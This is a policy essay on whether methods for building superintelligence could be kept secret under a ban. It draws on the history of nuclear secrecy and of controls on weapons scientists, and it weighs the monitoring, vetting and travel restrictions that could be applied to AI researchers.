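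The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that the report caused a stir when the government released it, because an official study had concluded that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one team. Nobody built the bomb, and the Nuclear Museum considers the result undetermined because censors removed so much of the report. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since the ones on this team were in the top quarter of American PhDs. They also already knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known when they started.

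Building a weapon from a design also requires fissile material. An appendix to the report estimated that producing the plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff and $10 million a year to run them. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the biggest barrier to a new nuclear state. Limited access to this material has therefore always backed up secrecy about bomb designs, and it is the stronger control.

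In their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that much of bomb-making relies on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. They had interviewed American weapons designers, and their examples included the judgement to know when a computer simulation is misleading. They pointed out that most later nuclear programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though the scientists involved knew the bomb worked. Britain needed more than five years from its decision to its first test in 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if designers stopped practising and retired without training successors.

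The United States later lost some of this knowledge by accident. In the 2000s it needed more Fogbank, a classified warhead material, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and nearly all the staff who knew had left. Engineers eventually learned to make it again, but the work took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

The Livermore result and the 1995 argument are compatible. Three clever people in a library can produce a crude design, but manufacturing reliable weapons takes people who have done it before. AI also relies on both written knowledge and practical experience, but in different proportions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a program called nanoGPT that can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. Its two main files are about 300 lines each, and anyone can copy them exactly, whereas a machinist following a drawing can introduce errors. Large training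 runs are harder to copy. Meta reported that unexpected faults interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model 419 times over 54 days on about 16,000 H100 chips. A paper that lists those faults may not teach a newcomer how to keep such a cluster running.

Much of this skill matters only at large scale, which makes a ban harder to enforce. A group training a superintelligence on 16 chips would not need to know how to manage 16,000. As R falls towards the reach of a small cluster, the part of AI that is hardest to write down becomes less necessary, and the violator mainly needs the short written part, which can be copied perfectly. Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium, so once limits on compute no longer work, secrecy about methods would have no stronger control behind it.

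Some tacit skill would still help a small project. Experienced researchers have a better sense of which experiments are worth running and why a training run is going wrong. Nobody knows how much time this saves, but a government could find out by repeating the Livermore experiment. It could give capable graduates the public literature and 16 H100s, keep them away from people at the leading companies, and measure how many years they are behind those companies.

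### The case for publishing everything

Some people who want to delay superintelligence think secrecy is the greater danger. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, set out "Plan A" in *AI 2040*. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the meantime, companies would continue developing AI slowly and make nearly all of their research public. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the trained parameters that make up a finished model.

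A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, proposes that training take place on campuses that both governments monitor. Anyone could see the code and results, or pay to run experiments there. To prevent theft of the weights, the campus would send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and a copy of everything sent would be public. At that rate, the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take nearly eight days to send at one byte per parameter. A program the size of nanoGPT would take a fraction of a second, so the limit that protects weights could not keep methods secret even if the plan didn't make the code public.

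Openness would let rivals check each other. A company planning an illegal training run might outwit a few overworked government auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in its records. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems for danger, describes checking companies without that openness. For a recent report on risks at the leading companies, METR had to justify every question in advance. The companies could redact what they had told it, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Cotra supports full openness but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, since companies would have to give up their most valuable secrets and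 the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

The plan also predicts that openness will slow discovery. Companies look for better methods partly to get ahead of competitors, and they lose that advantage if competitors see each method immediately. Critics answer that AI advanced quickly when companies shared their work. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its models on it. Ho's estimate of a threefold yearly fall in required compute covers 2012 to 2023, when most leading laboratories published freely. This is good evidence that openness alone would not slow research much, though companies in those years could still profit from a shared method by having more chips or better products.

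A more serious objection is that published methods would also reach prohibited AI projects hidden from the authorities. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that researchers experimenting with small models could find a new approach to AI, and that tens of thousands of groups might then be able to build superintelligence with it.

The AI Futures Project accepts that new methods would leak and that no one could take them back, so it proposes steering research towards improvements that do not spread easily. A new architecture or a better optimiser fits in a short paper, so the two governments would discourage work on those. They would prefer progress from larger training runs, huge collections of training tasks, software designed around particular hardware, and methods that help only at large scale. A covert project could read about all of these and still lack the chips or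 data to use them.

This distinction is probably the most useful idea in the plan for anyone designing a publication rule. It gives officials a reason to consider how little a reader would need in order to use a result, as well as how much the result improves AI. But it is useful only while covert projects are short of compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a related worry. The plan would let the world's total compute grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040 while holding methods back, so if the deal collapsed, developers could apply new methods to far more hardware than exists today.

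The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives rough guesses of how much progress in methods would leak under different rules. Its authors, who say they are not security experts, guess 67% if companies publish everything, 47% if researchers work behind a security barrier but go home at night, and 14% even if researchers have to live on site with no way to send information out.

On these guesses, secrecy would lengthen the 8.4 years of the earlier example, in which methods improve threefold a year. If a covert project discovered nothing itself and received only the leaked share of each year's improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, R would reach V after 12.5 years with full publication, 18 years with the barrier, and 60 years with researchers confined on site. With no leaks, R would never reach V. The calculation overstates the benefit of secrecy, since a real project would also make its own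 discoveries, and it leaves out Plan A's attempt to slow research. But it suggests that an ordinary security barrier would add only a few years compared with publishing everything.

The plan calls for publication because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. Publication would let outside experts challenge a company's claim that its next model is safe. Under a full ban there would be no next model to judge, so this argument would mostly no longer apply. The supplement includes an option to "shut it all down", similar to MIRI's proposal, and notes that this option would not need public debate about new safety claims because companies would not be making any. Inspectors would still need to see researchers' work, but it would not have to be published.

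In the online discussion of the plan, one critic of the AI Futures Project proposed giving only researchers with security clearances access to advanced work, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient method, and each could use it without the other knowing. Keeping the method from the public would reduce the number of possible violators from thousands to two, but those two could hide the most chips. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to the idea if governments had the will to do it.

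## How were nuclear weapons scientists watched and restrained, and did it work?

A dangerous method restricted to researchers with security clearances stays secret only as long as none of them reveals it. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons scientists since the 1940s. They have investigated these scientists, confined them to secret towns, paid them to stay in their own countries, questioned them under UN mandates and, in Iran, killed them.

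### Clearances and compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, badge colours showed what each person could learn. A 2021 review in Inference of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy describes the system. Guards wore yellow badges and could enter technical areas, but nobody could tell them anything classified. Technicians wore red and could learn secrets only within their own jobs. Scientists wore white, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, started a weekly colloquium for all of them. This probably helped them build the bomb faster, but it also let a disloyal scientist learn far more than his own part of the work.

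After the war, Congress required an investigation of anyone who would handle nuclear secrets. Applicants filled in a Personal Security Questionnaire, and FBI agents then interviewed their friends and neighbours. Those who passed received a Q clearance, named after the questionnaire. A physicist who spent the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos passed this investigation, but nobody would tell him or his office-mate anything, including what they were supposed to be doing, so they worked on a physics problem of their own.

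Investigators repeat the checks, because a person's debts, beliefs and friendships can change. Staff who handle weapons or large amounts of bomb material must also be recertified every year under the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program. Supervisors, medical staff and security officials each review these workers, who also take random drug and alcohol tests. People with clearances must report foreign travel in advance, as well as any close and continuing contact with foreign citizens.

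The laboratories still have contact with foreigners under these rules. *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (National Academies, 1999) reports that in 1998 the three American weapons laboratories received about 6,400 foreign visitors, including 1,800 from countries that the government considered sensitive, and their staff made about 5,800 official trips abroad. Officials checked some visitors' names with the intelligence services, aiming to finish within ten days but often taking far longer. The report argues against severe limits on these contacts because 98 to 99% of the world's research took place outside the Energy Department's laboratories and weapons scientists needed to follow it.

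American law also treats sharing know-how as a kind of export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to China, and the company may need a licence. The regulation 10 CFR Part 810 applies the same idea to nuclear technology. Americans need the Energy Department's permission to help foreigners with reactors or with making fissile material, and the rule covers advice as well as equipment, even if none of it is secret. In 2017, a court sentenced Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, to two years in prison after he recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned power company without permission.

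### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union controlled its nuclear scientists' lives at home as well as at work. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by the physicist Oleg Bukharin, describes ten nuclear cities that did not appear on maps. Sarov, where scientists designed the first Soviet bomb, lay in a restricted area of 232 square kilometres behind double fences and 1,400 guards. In a zone outside the fences, every resident needed a permit, and outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

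To live there, workers needed a recommendation from someone already in the programme and then had to pass an investigation by the security service, later called the KGB. On arrival, they signed an agreement not to reveal even the names of nearby rivers. Censors read their letters, and workers could not make private calls to the outside world. At first, they could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment and family emergencies. By 1954, selected workers could go away on holiday, but those who stayed received a bonus of half a month's salary. Residents could not leave freely until 1957, and then only for a day at a time.

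Residents of the Soviet closed cities accepted the restrictions partly out of fear of punishment, but also out of patriotism and because they had better food, housing and health care than other Soviet citizens. When the government asked the people of Ozersk, a plutonium city in the Urals, whether to open it, they voted in 1989 and 1999 to keep it closed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). The prisoners who built the cities had none of these benefits. After finishing their work, they served out their sentences in remote Arctic camps, and the authorities then sent them to distant regions so that they could not talk to anyone who mattered.

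The controls did keep some secrets. American intelligence knew little about what happened inside the Soviet centres that produced fissile material, even though it had found all of them by 1965 because the plants were enormous and visible from above. In 1964, the Americans judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union was producing much enriched uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. But Bukharin reports that Soviet engineers had run a pilot centrifuge plant since 1957 and had a full industrial plant working by 1964.

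### The German scientists who went home

In 1945, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union tried to capture Germany's scientists, partly to deny them to each other. An American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. The Western Allies then held ten leading German nuclear scientists for six months in an English country house with hidden microphones. Under a wider programme, Operation Paperclip, the United States brought in about 1,600 German specialists, mostly in rocketry and other military technology rather than nuclear physics. Officials played down some specialists' Nazi records to get them into the country.

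The Soviet Union searched Germany just as seriously. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went there when their country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. The Germans they brought back could not publish in Soviet journals, but the government rewarded successful work with prizes of up to 150,000 roubles. One recipient, Manfred von Ardenne, spent his prize on land for a private institute in East Germany.

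Soviet officials knew that most of these German scientists would eventually go home and talk to Western intelligence, so they kept the scientists away from direct work on weapons, concentrated many of them in separate laboratories, and made them wait through a two-year "cooling-off" period before leaving. The National Security Archive describes a British and American programme, DRAGON, that identified the Germans in the Soviet project and tried to find out when they would return. The returning scientists gave the West much of its first information about Soviet facilities, their staff and their technical plans.

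A cooling-off period works only if a person's knowledge goes out of date before they can leave. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had spent years designing centrifuges in a Soviet laboratory by the Black Sea, still had valuable knowledge when he was released in 1956. At a meeting in the Netherlands the next year, he realised that his design was much better than anything on display. He patented it in the West and joined the centrifuge industry. Soviet designers regarded the invention as theirs, but their managers decided not to object, because a complaint would have revealed that the Soviet Union was using centrifuges. Secrecy hid the Soviet plants for years but did not stop the design from spreading.

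### Paying Russian scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its closed cities ran short of money. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments worried that weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began work in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own laboratories. According to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), the ISTC had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with 74,000 participants. That is about $11,600 per participant, which is cheap for a security programme. Russia gave notice in 2011 that it would leave, and the centre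 later moved to Kazakhstan.

The best evidence on whether these payments worked comes from Ball and Gerber (2005). *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, the share was 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not.

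The difference could arise because grants went to better scientists, who had better prospects at home. But scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, so success at winning grants may not fully explain the difference. A bigger problem is that Russia's atomic ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out the bomb designers who worried Western governments most. It also measured what people said they would consider, not what they did. The American programme that supported the ISTC paid for the survey.

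Few scientists seem to have acted on their answers. Moody (1997), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise*, found no confirmed public case of a Russian nuclear weapon designer helping another country's programme, though other specialists from the Soviet military industry were working in Iran and Iraq. Russia was still monitoring weapons scientists' email and phone calls and restricting their travel, so the payments cannot be given all the credit. In 2011, however, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported strong indications that a foreign expert with a long career in another country's weapons programme had helped Iran develop a way to set off high explosives. News reports identified him as a veteran of a closed Soviet weapons laboratory. He said he had taught only civilian uses of explosives.

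The National Academies observed that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the American bomb, could cause harm even if large numbers of scientists did not emigrate. Suppose that 1,000 people know a secret and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving it away over a career. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Halving everyone's willingness, roughly the difference between the two groups in the survey, would lower that chance to 39%. To get it below 10%, a government would have to make each person ten times less likely to talk.

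### Questioning Iraq's scientists

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors questioned Iraqi scientists to find out what weapons the country had been building. Iraqi officials known as minders often sat in on the interviews, so a scientist who said too much could expect his government to know the same day. The scientists had good reason to fear this, because Saddam Hussein's government had tortured the nuclear chemist Hussain al-Shahristani and imprisoned him for about 11 years after he refused to work on a bomb.

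In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private and to take scientists and their families out of Iraq to do so. But many scientists insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. On 7 March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, 7 of them in the previous week. He doubted that anyone could speak freely inside the country. The American-led invasion began two weeks later, before the inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad.

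Frightened scientists could hide important evidence. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, buried plans and key parts for a centrifuge in his Baghdad garden and kept them from inspectors for about 12 years, then handed them to the Americans after the invasion. But many scientists who told inspectors in 2003 that the nuclear programme was over were telling the truth. American investigators concluded in 2004 that it had ended in 1991. A truthful scientist and a frightened one would both have denied that a programme existed, so inspectors could learn almost nothing from the denials. Offering to move a scientist's family abroad could change this only if he believed the offer and could accept it before his government found out.

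### Killing Iran's scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers with bombs and guns. Iran blamed Israel, which did not publicly accept responsibility. In November 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who Western intelligence services believed had led Iran's earlier work on a bomb. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it killed nuclear scientists openly. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died and that their deaths would set Iran's nuclear programme back by years.

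There is little sign that the earlier killings slowed the production of enriched uranium. Iran had installed about 8,600 centrifuges by the start of 2010 and about 19,000 by the end of 2013. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist whom Israel killed in 2025, had survived a bomb attack in 2010 and become head of Iran's atomic energy organisation the next year.

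Enrichment is the part of the programme that depends least on a few individuals, so the killings may have harmed Iran's ability to design a bomb more than its ability to enrich uranium. Nobody can show this from public evidence. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003 and had not restarted it by early 2025, so outsiders had no active bomb project whose progress they could compare before and after a killing. Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing.

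The killings also made inspection harder. A 2007 Security Council resolution had publicly listed both Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi among people whose assets governments should freeze and whose travel they should report. Iranian officials later accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names to the killers. They did not prove it, but a scientist who thinks meeting an inspector could get him killed will avoid the meeting. Many lawyers regard killing civilian scientists outside a war as murder under international law.

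### The people the controls missed

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, recount how he got clearance for atomic work after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him, despite concerns at MI5, the British security service. He moved to the American project during the war and worked at Los Alamos. After he returned to Britain, MI5 watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. It identified him as a spy only in 1949, after information emerged that someone in the British team had passed documents to the Soviet Union in 1944. Historians often estimate that his help brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

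MI5 also spent years watching people who had done nothing wrong. It intercepted Peierls's letters and tapped his phone, and it kept other colleagues of Fuchs under surveillance long after Fuchs's arrest. Some scientists lost access to secret work because of the tighter rules. Britain introduced "positive vetting", in which officials investigated a person's life instead of only checking the files for anything against them. This might have caught Fuchs, whose politics were fairly well known, but it would have been less useful against a spy with no political past.

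Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, needed much less access. In 1972, he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium company. Although he had only a limited clearance, he spent more than two weeks in 1974 at Urenco's Dutch plant translating secret German documents about its newest centrifuge, which drew a good deal on Zippe's work. Frits Veerman, a colleague who became suspicious, warned his superiors, but the firm later dismissed him. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to keep watching Khan instead of arresting him. Khan used what he had taken to help Pakistan build a bomb, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

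American laboratories had trouble with much more ordinary tasks. *Management and Planning* (1999), a report by a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reviewed decades of their failures. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission's new director of security inherited a backlog of more than 13,000 background investigations, and forty years later the backlog was over 120,000. By about 1990, one weapons laboratory had given Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. Some people had received clearances to shorten their walk from the car park. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for each of its armed guards, but the panel thought a foreign agent could probably apply for a visitor's pass and start a conversation instead of fighting his way in.

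The National Academies committee, which studied the same laboratories that year, did not think keeping foreigners out was the answer. The studies it knew of had not traced losses of classified information to foreign visitors or employees, and the most notorious recent American spies had been born in the United States. The committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for the few most important secrets and openness about nearly everything else. This is good advice if officials can tell which secrets are important. Following it would also have let the laboratories cancel thousands of unnecessary clearances and spend more time investigating the people who needed them.

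### Were the controls effective, or was the material scarce?

Despite these failures, only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which dismantled its six. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The low number does not show that controls on scientists worked, because a country with a good design, like the one from the Livermore experiment, would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

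Many countries also chose not to build a bomb. Japan has excellent nuclear scientists and several tonnes of separated plutonium under international inspection, so a lack of knowledge or material does not explain why it has no weapons. Alliances, treaties and public opinion account for much of the restraint in countries like Japan.

Iraq is a better comparison because the same government tried to build several kinds of weapon at about the same time. By January 1991, it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, which it could grow from small samples with equipment like that in a vaccine factory. Even with foreign advisers, it had not made enough enriched uranium for one nuclear bomb. Scarce material does not explain the whole difference, because nuclear weapons are also harder to engineer, but Iraq did succeed with the weapons whose ingredients it could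 easily make or buy.

However, the scarcity of material depended partly on the secrecy of knowledge. Centrifuge engineers helped keep enriched uranium scarce as long as they kept their methods secret, and Khan's theft mattered because it taught Pakistan how to make it.

A lack of expertise can itself also be a barrier. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and a warhead design from Khan's network, but it had few engineers who could make the machines work, and it gave up the programme in 2003 without enriching a useful amount of uranium. Hans Bethe and two other physicists estimated in 1976 that even a crude bomb would take at least six people, each highly skilled in a different field. South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons while relying almost entirely on its own experts to keep the programme secret, but Moody concludes that it took much longer than it would have with foreign help.

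Controls on people therefore seem to have delayed weapons programs, and the length of the delay depended on whom they were meant to stop. Fuchs's spying probably saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because it already had good physicists and would have built a bomb without him. Libya might have needed decades to train the people it lacked. If a weapon no longer required scarce material, controls on scientists would mainly cause delay, and the delay would be shortest for governments that already had capable scientists.

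## Could AI researchers be monitored in the same way?

Governments could watch nuclear weapons scientists partly because they had hired most of them, but nobody has a list of the people who could help build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that there could be from a few hundred to tens of millions of such people, depending on how much skill the work takes.

One estimate is that hundreds of people are critical to developing the most advanced models. The only source given for it is a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for such a model.

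To get their figure of 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, they added up the contributors listed for six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The total was 2,708, including 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and they rounded up to 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists. This method misses employees who worked on other projects and can count someone twice if they changed companies. A few months earlier, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, had estimated the same group at 1,000 to 2,000.

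About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, though some of them are students or recruiters. The estimate that tens of millions of people have basic skills is even looser. It draws on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. Another million or so work for the main chip companies, but that includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies instead of their employees, because a few rogue engineers could not build a chip factory.

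### How the group grows as the compute requirement falls

As long as superintelligence requires a huge data centre, inspectors could concentrate on about 5,000 people, because few outside the leading companies have run one. If the training run fits on 16 chips, many of the 70,000 conference-goers could probably do it. If someone also published the method with working code, a person with basic skills might be able to run it. The number of people to monitor therefore depends on whether the method stays secret, as well as on how much compute it needs. A violator who has to discover the method still needs unusual talent, but officials cannot know in advance who has that talent.

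The table shows how this growth would affect a programme of yearly interviews. The figures use three illustrative rates: one official can prepare, conduct and write up 100 interviews a year, one person in 10,000 would join a covert project, and an interview wrongly casts suspicion on one innocent person in 100.

| People to watch | Interviewers needed | People willing to join a covert project | Innocent people under suspicion |
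|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 70,000 | 700 | 7 | 700 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Investigators could look closely at 50 people and perhaps, at considerable cost, at 700. But 100,000 suspects a year would overwhelm any agency that tried to treat them fairly. Even this assumes that the interviews identify every guilty person.

### What Article IX would require

Article IX of the MIRI draft would divide the monitoring between national agencies and foreign inspectors. Each country's agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work came close to restricted research and tell them where the boundary was. It would also punish violations, run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, and share the reports with the international Research Controls division. Combining these jobs would give researchers another reason to keep quiet, because the agency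 receiving their reports could also punish them.

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it was complying, so the inspectors would include officials from both countries. They could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, track where these people worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. There are precedents for most of this. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff.

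Scher gives the example of someone who has left an AI company and says his new startup makes a permitted product. Inspectors would question him to check whether this was true. Under Article IX, his government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which would protect him from foreign officials who wanted to threaten or recruit him. But if he secretly worked for his government, it would hear what he told the inspectors, as Iraq's government did when its scientists spoke in front of minders.

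Tracking employment depends less on honesty. If a dozen specialists left their jobs in the same month and did not appear to take new ones, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they were. Flyorov noticed a similar sign in 1942, when Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. But a ban would make thousands of researchers stop publishing and change jobs at once, and many of them would have nothing to hide. The method would probably work better a few years later, when most of them had settled into other work.

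Organisations that seemed likely to break the rules would have to declare themselves to inspectors, and Scher lists stricter measures for them. Software would record what employees did on their work devices, and a program could search the records so inspectors would not have to read them all. Researchers might have to work in secured rooms without their own phones or laptops, while inspectors checked the door and network logs. The organisation would register its research plans in advance and keep records of its code, meetings and computing jobs.

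Five or more employees from different divisions would also regularly sign a statement that nobody was doing or planning restricted research. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks the signatures would be cheap to collect but would not stop a highly competent adversary. They might still deter an ordinary company, because its managers would need five people to lie for them, and any of the five could later report the lie.

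These measures suit a former AI company that wants to keep selling its existing models. People running a covert project would not declare it, so inspectors would have to find it in other ways, including through whistleblowers.

### How AI researchers differ from weapons scientists

A government can threaten to end the career of a scientist it employs by taking away his clearance, but most AI researchers work for private companies or universities and can move to a competitor. The companies have also guarded their secrets much less closely than weapons laboratories did. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, any employee with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

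OpenAI has been trying to change this. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* described new limits in 2025 on which employees could see or discuss sensitive work. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of NDTV's sources. Two months later, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. Despite the tighter security, the companies could not have given inspectors a reliable record of who knew what.

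Weapons scientists also agreed to investigation and monitoring before learning any secrets. A ban would apply to AI researchers who had never agreed to such conditions and already had the knowledge. A government could make interviews compulsory, but this would cause legal problems in countries with strong legal rights. In the United States, for example, a researcher could refuse to give answers that might incriminate him, unless prosecutors gave up the right to use them against him.

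A fence around a plutonium plant works because nobody can make plutonium at home, but AI researchers can do much of their thinking and programming on an ordinary laptop, then connect to chips somewhere else. Software on a work computer would not record what a researcher did on another machine in the evening. The 8 H100s that were enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's study would also fit in a small office.

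AI researchers move between countries far more freely than people in the Soviet closed cities could. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign citizens, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. A researcher who disliked the ban could go to a country that had not joined it. Scher suggests adopting the methods the United States uses to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting. But those staff chose secret work, and many AI researchers could return to a home in another country.

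AI researchers are easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists, who lived in towns that were not on the map. Most of the 5,000 have put their names on papers for years, so a government starting today could find them from public sources. It would have a harder time finding people who began training after the ban and never published.

### What governments and companies already do

China already restricts the movements of some AI researchers. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Before then, some AI engineers only had to report their trips. By the autumn, the approval rule also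 covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry concerned did not comment.

Since 15 September, published rules have also let China's authorities stop people from leaving the country if they break technology import and export controls. The authorities can also bar people who do something illegal abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define such offences vaguely and change them easily. China has also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of its most advanced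 models. The proposal would exempt research that is already public, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

U.S. controls mostly restrict what foreigners may see. Gamalski's *Understanding U.S. Deemed Export Rules* (2025) explains that the deemed-export rules cover source code and can apply to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

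The government had imposed the controls in a letter it never published. The department lifted them on 30 June, although The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that only approved American institutions could use Mythos. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Instead, a presidential memorandum in June offered willing companies help vetting their staff.

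The United States has loosened controls on AI as well as tightened them. A rule that took effect on 19 November removed the Biden administration's export control on the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The government had already said it would not enforce that control.

AI companies do some vetting of their own. Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely by 2024, which raised fears of prejudice against workers of Asian ancestry, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. OpenAI now warns employees about strangers who might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one training scenario, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child.

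Both governments use these measures to keep knowledge from their rivals, not to stop AI research. A ban could reuse China's lists and approval procedures, but the American rules would help less because they hardly restrict American citizens. Article IX would also require each country to let the other's officials question its best researchers, but both governments have spent the past year tightening their rules against this kind of contact.

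### Paying researchers to do something else

Payment could persuade some researchers to accept monitoring. A government could offer them well-paid work on medicine, AI safety or the inspection system itself in return for giving interviews and reporting their travel. Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC's payments to former Soviet weapons scientists as evidence that incentives can supplement penalties. A ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and without another income they would be easier for a covert project to recruit.

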